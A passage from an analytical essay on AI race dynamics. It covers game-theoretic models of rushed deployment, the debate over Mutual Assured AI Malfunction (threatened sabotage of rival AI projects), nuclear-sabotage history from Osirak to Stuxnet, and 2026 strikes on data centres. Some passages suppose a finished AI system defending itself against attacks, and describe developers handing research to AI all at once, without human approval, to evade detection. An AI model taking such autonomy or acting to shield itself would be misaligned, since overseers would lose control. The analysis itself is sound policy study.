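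A simple version with invented numbers shows how both companies can end up deploying too early. There is a 60% chance that both products are safe and a 40% chance that both are unsafe. Tests are always accurate but take the whole first period. In that period, a company with a safe product earns 60 if it deploys alone and 30 if both deploy. The second-period market is worth 200, which the companies split equally if they entered together. If one entered first, it gets 150 and the other gets 50. Deploying an unsafe product early costs a company 100 and ends its sales.

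| This company's choice | Its expected profit if the other waits | Its expected profit if the other deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the tests | 60 | 30 |
| Deploy early | 86 | 38 |

Each company does better by deploying early, whatever the other does. Both therefore deploy early and earn 38 each, although they would have earned 60 each if both had waited. This happens without any threat of theft, sabotage or shutdown.

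Some versions of Choi and colleagues' model have two stable outcomes, in which the companies either both wait or both deploy early. When both deploy early, each hurries only because it expects the other to, which the paper calls a race driven by fear of missing out. Such a race can happen when tests reveal more than watching a competitor's launch would. A credible sign that a competitor will wait could be enough to prevent it.

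Competition can also make companies deploy too slowly. If tests are poor and the products share the same faults, each company would rather learn about problems from the other's launch than from its own. Both may then wait, even though they would do better overall if both launched and learned from the result. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, the outcome changes from a race to the bottom to too little deployment. At still higher risk, nobody deploys early, whether they compete or cooperate. A race is more likely when the first-mover advantage is stronger or the products' faults are more alike.

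A company without competitors may still deploy at the wrong time, because it ignores both the harm it does not pay for and the benefits it cannot charge for. Its timing suits society only if it pays for the same share of the harm as it captures of the benefits, such as a tenth of each. A developer whose product could cause a catastrophe far larger than its assets would probably pay for a much smaller share of the harm than it captures of the benefits, and would deploy too soon. Choi and colleagues suggest correcting this through liability rules, but think direct regulation may also be necessary because governments have few ways to reduce first-mover advantages.

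The model does not include theft, but the numerical example can show where theft would matter. A company with no competitor expects 120 if it waits for the tests and 116 if it deploys early, so it waits. Now suppose it expects a thief to copy the product and enter the market in the second period. Waiting is then worth only 60, because the thief would take half the market, while deploying early is worth 86, because many early customers would stay. The company therefore deploys before its tests are finished. This is use-it-or-lose-it pressure, even though deploying early does nothing to stop the theft.

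A company with an equally advanced competitor already in the market would deploy early even without a threat of theft. The threat can change the decision of a company that is far enough ahead to feel safe waiting, but such companies are rare because leads last a few months.

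## Threats by rival states to sabotage AI projects

Sabotage can take away the computers a company needs to run its model, so the threat of sabotage should give a developer more reason to hurry than the threat of theft. Yet some strategists want states to threaten sabotage openly, because they expect the threat to slow AI projects.

### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower every other state, perhaps even one with nuclear weapons. Rivals could not rely on that state's promises and would also be in danger if it lost control of the system, so they would rather sabotage the project than let it finish. Each government would know this about the others and would hold back from seeking dominance.

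The attacks they have in mind get more severe step by step:

1. Spies find out what a rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the model, its training data or its chips.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this would probably be unnecessary.
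5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, and the dispute becomes a general conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are now easy targets. Their data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

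Under MAIM, a state would disrupt a rival's AI project before it became dangerous, whereas mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that the name recalls, relies on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the saboteur can stay anonymous, because the prospect of losing the project may deter a government no matter who is responsible.

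They also recommend several measures to keep the arrangement stable. Governments should tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage and how the response would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a minor cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build data centres away from cities, allow inspections, and develop ways to verify where chips are. They should also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance.

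Schelling wanted each side's retaliatory weapons to be safe from attack, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on keeping each side's AI projects vulnerable. This might work partly because a half-trained model, unlike a bomber that can take off at any time, is of little use to anybody, so a state that fears sabotage would gain little by deploying it early. The pressure to rush appears later, when the project is close enough to completion that a sprint might succeed.

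### Slowing down or hurrying to finish

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that even a believable threat of sabotage might not stop a determined state. The state would lose roughly as much by halting its project as it would to sabotage, so it may as well continue. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr likewise doubts that the threat would deter a side that could race to finish first.

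A hypothetical example shows when hurrying makes sense. A project needs 12 more months if it tests carefully and 4 months if it does not. A finished system is worth 100, unless an accident makes it worthless. The chance of an accident is 10% with careful testing and 40% without. A rival may destroy the project at a hazard rate of *h* per month until the system is finished, after which the system can protect itself. The project can instead accept limits and inspections, which end the threat and leave it with something worth 30.

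Finishing carefully is then worth 90·e^(−12*h*) on average, and rushing is worth 60·e^(−4*h*).

| Hazard per month | Finish carefully | Rush | Accept limits | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 71 | 55 | 30 | Finish carefully |
| 0.1 | 27 | 40 | 30 | Rush |
| 0.2 | 8 | 27 | 30 | Accept limits |

Threats are dangerous when the hazard is between about 0.05 and 0.17, because rushing is then the project's best option. A weaker threat is not worth reacting to, and a stronger one makes the project give up because it expects a sprint to fail.

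Four changes to the example show what this depends on:

- If accepting limits is worth nothing, rushing is the best choice at every hazard above 0.05. This is the situation that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr described.
- If a rushed project needs only one month instead of four, rushing stays the best choice until the hazard reaches about 0.69.
- If rushing is conspicuous and doubles the hazard, it is never the best choice. The project finishes carefully up to a hazard of about 0.09 and accepts limits above that.
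- If the system has to survive 12 months of use before it can protect itself, rushing is again never the best choice, because it leaves the project exposed for most of the same period.

The assumption that a finished system can protect itself is more plausible for cyberattacks than for physical attacks. A model that is good at hacking could immediately start fixing security flaws in its owner's software, and might stop a cyberattack. But it could not stop a missile from hitting a data centre until someone had designed, built and installed better defences. A project that fears only hackers therefore has more to gain from finishing early than one that fears bombs.

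Hendrycks and Khoja accept, for the sake of argument, that a rival might race whatever the consequences, but reply that MAIM would still help. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push the rival towards safer ones, and it would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it ignored a series of milder attacks, other states would at least know its intentions. This answer is reasonable if the rival reacts by improving its protection, but less convincing if it reacts by cutting its testing, which requires no spending and lets it finish sooner.

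### What rivals can see

A threat of sabotage can discourage a state from rushing only if its rivals would notice the rush in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often would not. Foreign governments can try to track chips, computing power and data centres, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm, a new model design or a more efficient way of learning from data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, even though it was a commercial product from a company that many people were already watching.

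The essay describes two kinds of mistake. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take it for a superintelligence project, and order sabotage that provokes retaliation. Or they might miss a powerful new design and do nothing. More spying is an imperfect remedy, because the same spies could steal secrets that help their own side get ahead. Spies also have a lot to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models.

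Another danger is that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and deploy it before its rivals understood what had happened. Each government knows the other could do this, so if one seems close, the other may attack without waiting for better information, and the first may attack to prevent that. This is Schelling's spiral applied to data centres instead of bombers. The essay traces the spiral only as far as the decision to attack, but a project that expected an attack could also respond by deploying its system immediately.

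Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They propose threatening sabotage over one recognisable activity, which they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with no people involved in the research. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, had argued that this process could be over in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months to years by most projections. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Washington think tank IAPS, a process this slow would probably give China time to notice and react.

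The total length of a recursion matters less than how much of it remains when a rival is ready to act. If a recursion takes six months, and a foreign government needs five to detect it, agree on what it means and prepare an attack, the project is exposed to attack for only the last month.

The threat of sabotage also affects how much autonomy developers give AI systems. A project crosses Hendrycks and Khoja's line when it lets AI systems do research without human approval. If rivals could carry out their threat in time, it would discourage the project from doing this and so keep people involved for longer. But if the project thought it could finish before anybody noticed, the same threat would give it a reason to hand over the research all at once, because a gradual handover would give spies more time to detect it.

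Two essays in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race is dangerous. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a broad range of tasks. Governments would be guessing about each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage argues that fast competition is dangerous because companies and countries cut corners on safety and security to keep up. Developers who expect sabotage have a reason to move fast but also a reason to keep their work secret. The threat would therefore tend to produce speed without openness, which does not help under Kreps's argument because it depends on both.

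### Threats that rivals only half believe

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points. They judge it weaker on four and are uncertain about the other three. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, for example, but AI improves gradually, so a country could advance in steps too small to seem worth a war. Governments also regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and those attitudes would have to change before the threat sounded serious.

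Sabotage could also bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM and instead threaten massive retaliation, protect its projects and conceal their progress, although they call this strategy risky.

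Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same nuclear policy to argue the opposite, that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has yet taken down the American power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. If vague American threats did deter them, that is a reason to expect such threats to deter cyberattacks on American AI projects too, and MAIM depends on those attacks being possible.

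Mueller thinks small attacks are particularly hard to deter. The United States could easily identify who had bombed its data centres, but it might never find out who had corrupted a training run, and a saboteur who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI projects in return may not help either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker AI industry to cripple the leader's.

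Leaders must also believe that AI matters enough to justify an attack. IAPS gives about 70% odds that China will see American superintelligence as a threat of this kind, since Chinese awareness of AI is likely to grow. It also notes that the Chinese establishment may find it hard to take predictions of decisive AI advantages seriously.

This uncertainty could make MAIM harmful by leading projects to shorten testing, whereas critics usually argue only that it would make MAIM ineffective. In the numerical example, a threat that the project half believed shortened testing more than one it dismissed or one it was sure would be carried out. If the critics are right about credibility, projects may half believe the threats of states that announce a policy of sabotage.

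### When a government would attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identify the political conditions that push governments towards preventive war and apply them to three scenarios in which AGI seems likely to upset the balance of power. They conclude that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that if one did happen, a country would more probably start it to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

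The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, extends the second conclusion from war to preventive attacks in general. According to the newsletter Import AI, the risk of such an attack is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that these changes will come quickly, and that the winner's lead will last.

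MAIM mostly concerns a weaker state sabotaging the leader, but if Burdette and Demelash are right, the project in second place has more to fear. A country that already has AGI knows what it can do and may have new weapons to attack with, while a country trying to catch up has to decide whether to risk a war over something it has never seen. The country in second place would have the stronger reason to finish in a hurry, before the leader decided to stop it. Their low estimate of the chance of war is more reassuring about missile strikes than about covert sabotage, which is inexpensive and which Mueller considers harder to deter than a major war.

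Import AI points out that these conclusions give people who brief governments an awkward choice, because officials who do not understand how powerful AI could become will not prepare for it, while those who do may become more willing to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts that the American government could manage this even if it tried, because AI companies get more attention and attract investment by promising dramatic change.

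*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against racing to build superintelligence. The usual case for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but if it would, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack first. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, the paper concludes that such a race would be more dangerous for international stability than the nuclear arms race, and would also raise the risks of losing control of AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

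The argument is strong against a government that races for dominance, because it relies on that government's own premise. It is weaker against companies that race for customers, since they would have a reason to continue even if nobody expected a decisive advantage. A foreign government might be unable to tell which kind of race it was watching.

### Game models and exercises

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries that each choose between a careful and an accelerated programme. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner gets *A* and the other gets the smaller amount *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger.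 Accelerating against a careful rival pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by improving its chance of coming first. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, this gain is 16. The table shows what one country can expect.

| This country / the other | Danger costs each 10 | Danger costs each 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful / careful | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated / careful | 66 | 51 |
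| Careful / accelerated | 34 | 19 |
| Accelerated / accelerated | 50 | 35 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, though they would each get 60 if both were cautious, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 25, a country does better by being cautious if it expects the other to be cautious, and by accelerating if it expects the other to accelerate. The countries then need a way to convince each other that they will be cautious, such as verification.

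A second version allows for many rounds, with a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in any given round. Countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If they stick to one strategy throughout, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

Here *C* is a country's payoff per round when both are careful, and *F* is its payoff from accelerating alone. With a danger cost of 10 and a 10% chance that AGI arrives each round, careful development has to yield only 0.67 more per round. With a 50% chance, it has to yield 6 more. Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is also when developers under threat would be most tempted to accelerate.

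The model has no option to sabotage, but adding one shows that the effect of sabotage depends on its target. Suppose first that the danger carries a penalty of 10 and saboteurs attack only accelerated programmes. If sabotage lowers an accelerating country's payoff by more than 6 on average, mutual caution becomes stable. If it lowers the payoff by more than 16, a country is never better off accelerating. MAIM is supposed to work this way.

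Now suppose that the danger means a loss of 25 and that a third country sabotages any project it can reach. A careful programme loses 15 on average because it is exposed for longer, while an accelerated one loses only 5. If the rival is careful, staying careful is now worth 45 and accelerating is worth 46. If the rival accelerates, staying careful is worth 4 and accelerating is worth 30. Both countries therefore accelerate, though they could have stayed careful without the threat. Sabotage can slow a race or speed it up, depending on whether the saboteur can tell a reckless project from a careful one.

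*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China as players in a game where sabotage is one of the moves. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but when the game is played once, they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

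Repetition makes matters worse in Root's model. This is surprising because Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can help countries cooperate if they are patient and can detect cheating. Small changes in assumptions can evidently reverse the result, so neither paper is good evidence of what the two governments would do.

Neither paper directly tests whether a threat of sabotage hastens deployment. Abraham and colleagues consider haste but not attacks. Root considers attacks, but the main results concern when countries fight or cooperate, not when a threatened project deploys its system.

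A series of RAND exercises with people gives a little more evidence about haste. In the exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the American government after the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. But participants were reacting to AGI's arrival, not running a project that somebody had threatened to destroy, and it is easier to skip procedures in an exercise than in office.

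### Reassuring a rival

A threatened project is less likely to rush if stopping leaves it with something worth having. In the first numerical example, accepting limits was worth 30. If it were worth 50, rushing would never be the best choice, however high the hazard. The country making the threat can therefore reduce the pressure to rush by offering a better deal, without strengthening the threat. It also has to convince the project that compliance will end the attacks, because a government would be foolish to accept inspections if it expected the sabotage to continue.

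Mazarr proposes that the United States and China rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put most weight on resilience.

Mueller divides the ways to prevent an attack into protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance. Reassurance matters because a government compares war with the alternative, and it may attack even with poor prospects if peace looks worse. He cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as an example. For AI, he suggests joint development or exchanges of technology between American and Chinese companies, and enough openness to ease fears about each country's intentions. A group of allied countries developing AI together might also reassure China a little, even if it excluded China, provided the allies seemed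 likely to restrain the United States.

Some of these measures conflict. A country cannot protect its data centres as well as possible while leaving them exposed to show that it means no harm. Sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. Deliberate vulnerability, which MAIM depends on, would be hard to arrange in the United States, where private companies own most of the infrastructure and have spread it widely. Mueller expects better results from measures that require few concessions, such as dialogue on shared risks and better methods for tracing cyberattacks, which make a government less likely to blame the wrong country.

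He also warns that reputations change slowly. Foreign governments notice whatever confirms their suspicions and trust actions over words, so a country that is racing hard will struggle to seem harmless, and slowing down may not help much at first. Promised rewards can be as hard to believe as threats. Rewards work best when they continue for as long as both sides keep the agreement, because each then has something to lose by breaking it.

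Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same RAND collection, think ordinary arms control is unlikely to work for AI. Civilian and military systems look so alike that inspectors would have to examine a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or distinct safety procedures. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products, or because outsiders would lose access to valuable markets.

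Clearer labels could help prevent one of the two mistakes described in the observability essay, in which a country sabotages a rival's ordinary cloud service because it believes the service is a threat. They would help less with automated AI research, because a civilian company can let its models design their successors in the same data centre that serves its customers, and a foreign government could not tell from the hardware that this work had started.

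## What sabotage did to earlier weapons programmes and to data centres

Nuclear history gives rough evidence of how projects respond to attack. A government whose project is attacked may give up, rebuild in secret, or rush to finish a bomb before the next attack. Only the last response resembles use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Iraq rebuilt in secret after the 1981 attack and rushed to finish a bomb in 1990.

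### Iraq before and after the Osirak raid

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq that had not yet started operating. The raid lasted less than two minutes. Senior American officials later credited it with preventing Iraq from having nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, and the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said it delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years.

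Dan Reiter thinks the raid delayed Iraq very little. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), he says the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Estimates of how much it could have made without interference vary enormously. The last column of the table uses 5 kg, the amount needed for the most sophisticated kind of bomb.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
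|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

Somebody would probably have interfered, because French technicians worked at the site every day and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited regularly. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods and used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off.

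Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of producing plutonium, and that enrichment proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists hadn't solved other problems either, such as the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core, so plutonium alone would not have been enough.

The raid also changed what Iraq wanted. In September 1981 Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist imprisoned since 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter their buildings and hide the heat they gave off. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear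 reactor* (2021) quotes a State Department assessment from August 1981, in which intelligence analysts judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a weapon.

Historians disagree about whether Iraq had a weapons programme before the attack. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but the source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whom several people accuse of exaggeration or worse. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on newer Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack triggered a new, covert weapons programme. The study describes the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife).

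Braut-Hegghammer also found that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route, so Tamsett is partly right. Even so, ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons. Some of that progress might have happened anyway, since Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s. But the secret programme began within three months of the attack, and Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel.

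Iraq built up its capacity slowly, over nine years. In 1990, Jafar expected to need until 1993 or 1994 to get enough centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, into operation.

Iraq hurried only after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and faced a war with the United States and its allies. In September, according to the Federation of American Scientists, it began a crash effort to extract enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and make a weapon by April 1991. Inspectors were supposed to be watching this fuel, so taking it risked exposing the programme Iraq had hidden for nine years. Air raids wrecked key facilities on 17 January 1991, about three months before the weapon was due.

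Iraq's crash effort is the nearest match in the nuclear record to use-it-or-lose-it pressure. With an attack approaching, Iraq replaced a slow plan with a quick, risky one that relied on fuel it already had. But it had created the deadline itself by invading Kuwait, and it presumably wanted a deterrent at least as much as it feared losing the fuel.

### How much Stuxnet delayed Iran

The Stuxnet worm is the best-known case of covert sabotage. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used IAEA inspection reports to estimate the damage. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010; the number installed had peaked at 8,692. Up to a tenth of the plant's centrifuges broke in an ordinary year, so it seems to have lost as many in a few months as it would normally lose in a year.

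Most of the visible trouble was in one section of the plant, which held 18 groups of 164 linked centrifuges. Twelve groups were enriching uranium in June 2009 and only six in November. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. Yet the plant's total output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly that winter.

Estimates of the delay range from two years to none. The two-year figure comes from a newspaper headline reproduced in a Department of Defense (2010) press digest. In *What Cyber Attack?*, Jones (2011) calculated that Iran was making about 90 kg of low-enriched uranium a month, 60% more than in 2009. In a February 2011 update reported by Dawn, Albright and his colleagues took a middle position. They thought the worm had slowed the plant's expansion and used up scarce spare centrifuges, but had not delayed the growth of the uranium stockpile.

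Much of this disagreement is about which baseline to use. Jones compares Iran's output with what it had produced before, while Albright and his colleagues compare it with what the plant should have been able to produce, which was much more. Nobody can observe how quickly Natanz would have grown without the worm, and Albright and his colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the equipment Stuxnet was designed to attack.

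*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argues that Stuxnet may have helped Iran on balance. The worm exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and the number of centrifuges rose after its discovery, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013). Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* adds that Iran's low-enriched stockpile grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. This is good evidence that Stuxnet did not stop the programme, but weak evidence that the worm accelerated it, because Iran was already expanding the plant before the damage began.

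Iran took two steps at about this time that were probably not reactions to the Stuxnet worm. It had been building a secret underground enrichment plant near Qom, which it disclosed in September 2009, and it started enriching some uranium to nearly 20% in February 2010. The worm came to light only in mid-2010, and the Iranians probably did not know until then why their centrifuges were breaking. If Iran buried the plant because it feared an attack, it more likely feared bombs than sabotage.

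### Every known attack since 1941

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) summarised their study of the consequences of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Only two came in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007, and both modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attacker missed or did not know where to aim. In 1991, for example, the United States and its allies did not know about some of Iraq's facilities.

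The successful strikes hit programmes that had concentrated their work in one place and were still far from a bomb. Sixteen cases is a small sample, and governments presumably prefer to attack when they expect to succeed, so a typical programme may be harder to delay than these results suggest. The study measured delay but not whether anyone cut corners in response.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers attacks on nuclear programmes that governments carried out or seriously considered up to 2000. It found that states accept substantial costs if they believe a rival's bomb would seriously threaten them, and found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attacks.

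In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state's reaction to an attack depends on how advanced its nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find new suppliers. A state that can already produce bomb material needs less time to recover, and its officials and scientists have a greater stake in continuing. For states in between, the results are mixed. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis and gives Iran as an example of a state whose programme an attack might speed up.

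### Iran since the bombing of 2025

Israel and the United States tested that prediction in June 2025 with a twelve-day bombing campaign. It destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran declared that year and has never let inspectors see, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American aircraft dropped 14 huge bombs designed to penetrate deep underground. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, cites reports that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought the delay might be only a few months. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in late February 2026.

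We don't know whether Iran has since sped up its nuclear programme, because the attacks ended most outside observation. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 the IAEA did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The agency also could not account for 441 kg of uranium, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026). Iranian officials have rejected proposals to send their enriched uranium abroad.

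Iran now says it is keeping inspectors out because of the threat of further attacks. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused to discuss monitoring while under threat but promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed. The United States, Britain, France and Germany have demanded that it restore access. Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%, a level suitable for weapons, according to Stephen in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

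A government would behave this way if it were racing to build a bomb, if it had little left to protect and wanted its enemies to think otherwise, or if it were using its uranium to bargain. Braut-Hegghammer's prediction about speed therefore remains untested. Her warning that strikes drive work into secret has held up better, as has Fuhrmann and Kreps's view that secret sites would limit what bombing Iran could achieve.

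### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, during the same war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. Drones and missiles were also causing accidental damage in Gulf cities at the time, but Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon.

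The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power. Amazon divides its Emirati region into three zones so that one can fail without stopping the others, but the strikes took two offline. They disrupted banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery services, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article adds that the American military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected it. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region.

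Amazon said it was restoring service as fast as it could but expected a prolonged recovery, according to *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (Bloomberg, 2026). Iran then hit the sites again. *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware) later reported that repairs would take several months, even if the fighting stopped.

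No AI developer is known to have lost a frontier training run in these attacks, or to have released a model sooner because of them. But the attacks show that a state will strike commercial data centres in wartime, that drones alone can disable them, and that repairs can take as long as one American AI company's typical lead over another.

### What an AI project could and couldn't hide

After the strike on Osirak, Iraq spent nine years building a larger project in secret. An AI company would struggle to do the same. Jones estimated that a secret plant with 3,772 centrifuges, fewer than half the number at Natanz, could make enough material for a bomb each year, and that inspectors would struggle to find it. Frontier data centres are much harder to hide, and Kahn (2026) observes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that they have addresses that drones can hit.

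An AI company could, however, hide a decision to hurry. Satellite images would not show that it had cut a test short or let a model run experiments without supervision. Hurrying is also easier for an AI company than for a bomb programme, because a poorly tested model may work well enough to be tempting to use, while an unfinished bomb is useless. The closest parallel is therefore Iraq in 1990, which already had the uranium and expected a war within months. A company in a similar position would have a finished model, incomplete tests and a warning of an imminent attack on its data centres. A single crash programme under a dictator is weak evidence of what such a company would do, but it shows that a threatened project may abandon caution even when it has little chance of finishing in time.

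Losing inspectors is more worrying for MAIM because its supporters also recommend inspections. Iraq hid its work from inspectors after an attack, and Iran shut them out. An AI project that expected sabotage would have a similar reason to refuse inspectors, since their safety reports could also help an attacker choose targets.

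## Government shutdowns and approaching rules as deadlines

In June 2026 a US government order took Anthropic's newest public model offline for almost three weeks, with only a few hours' warning. Most laws take effect on a date known in advance, and many of them exempt products already on sale, so developers have a reason to launch before that date.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

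On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that this part did not authorise mandatory licensing.

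Trump had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that it would stifle innovation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the only substantive difference was that the draft allowed 90 days of access. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

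Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few of its Project Glasswing partners.

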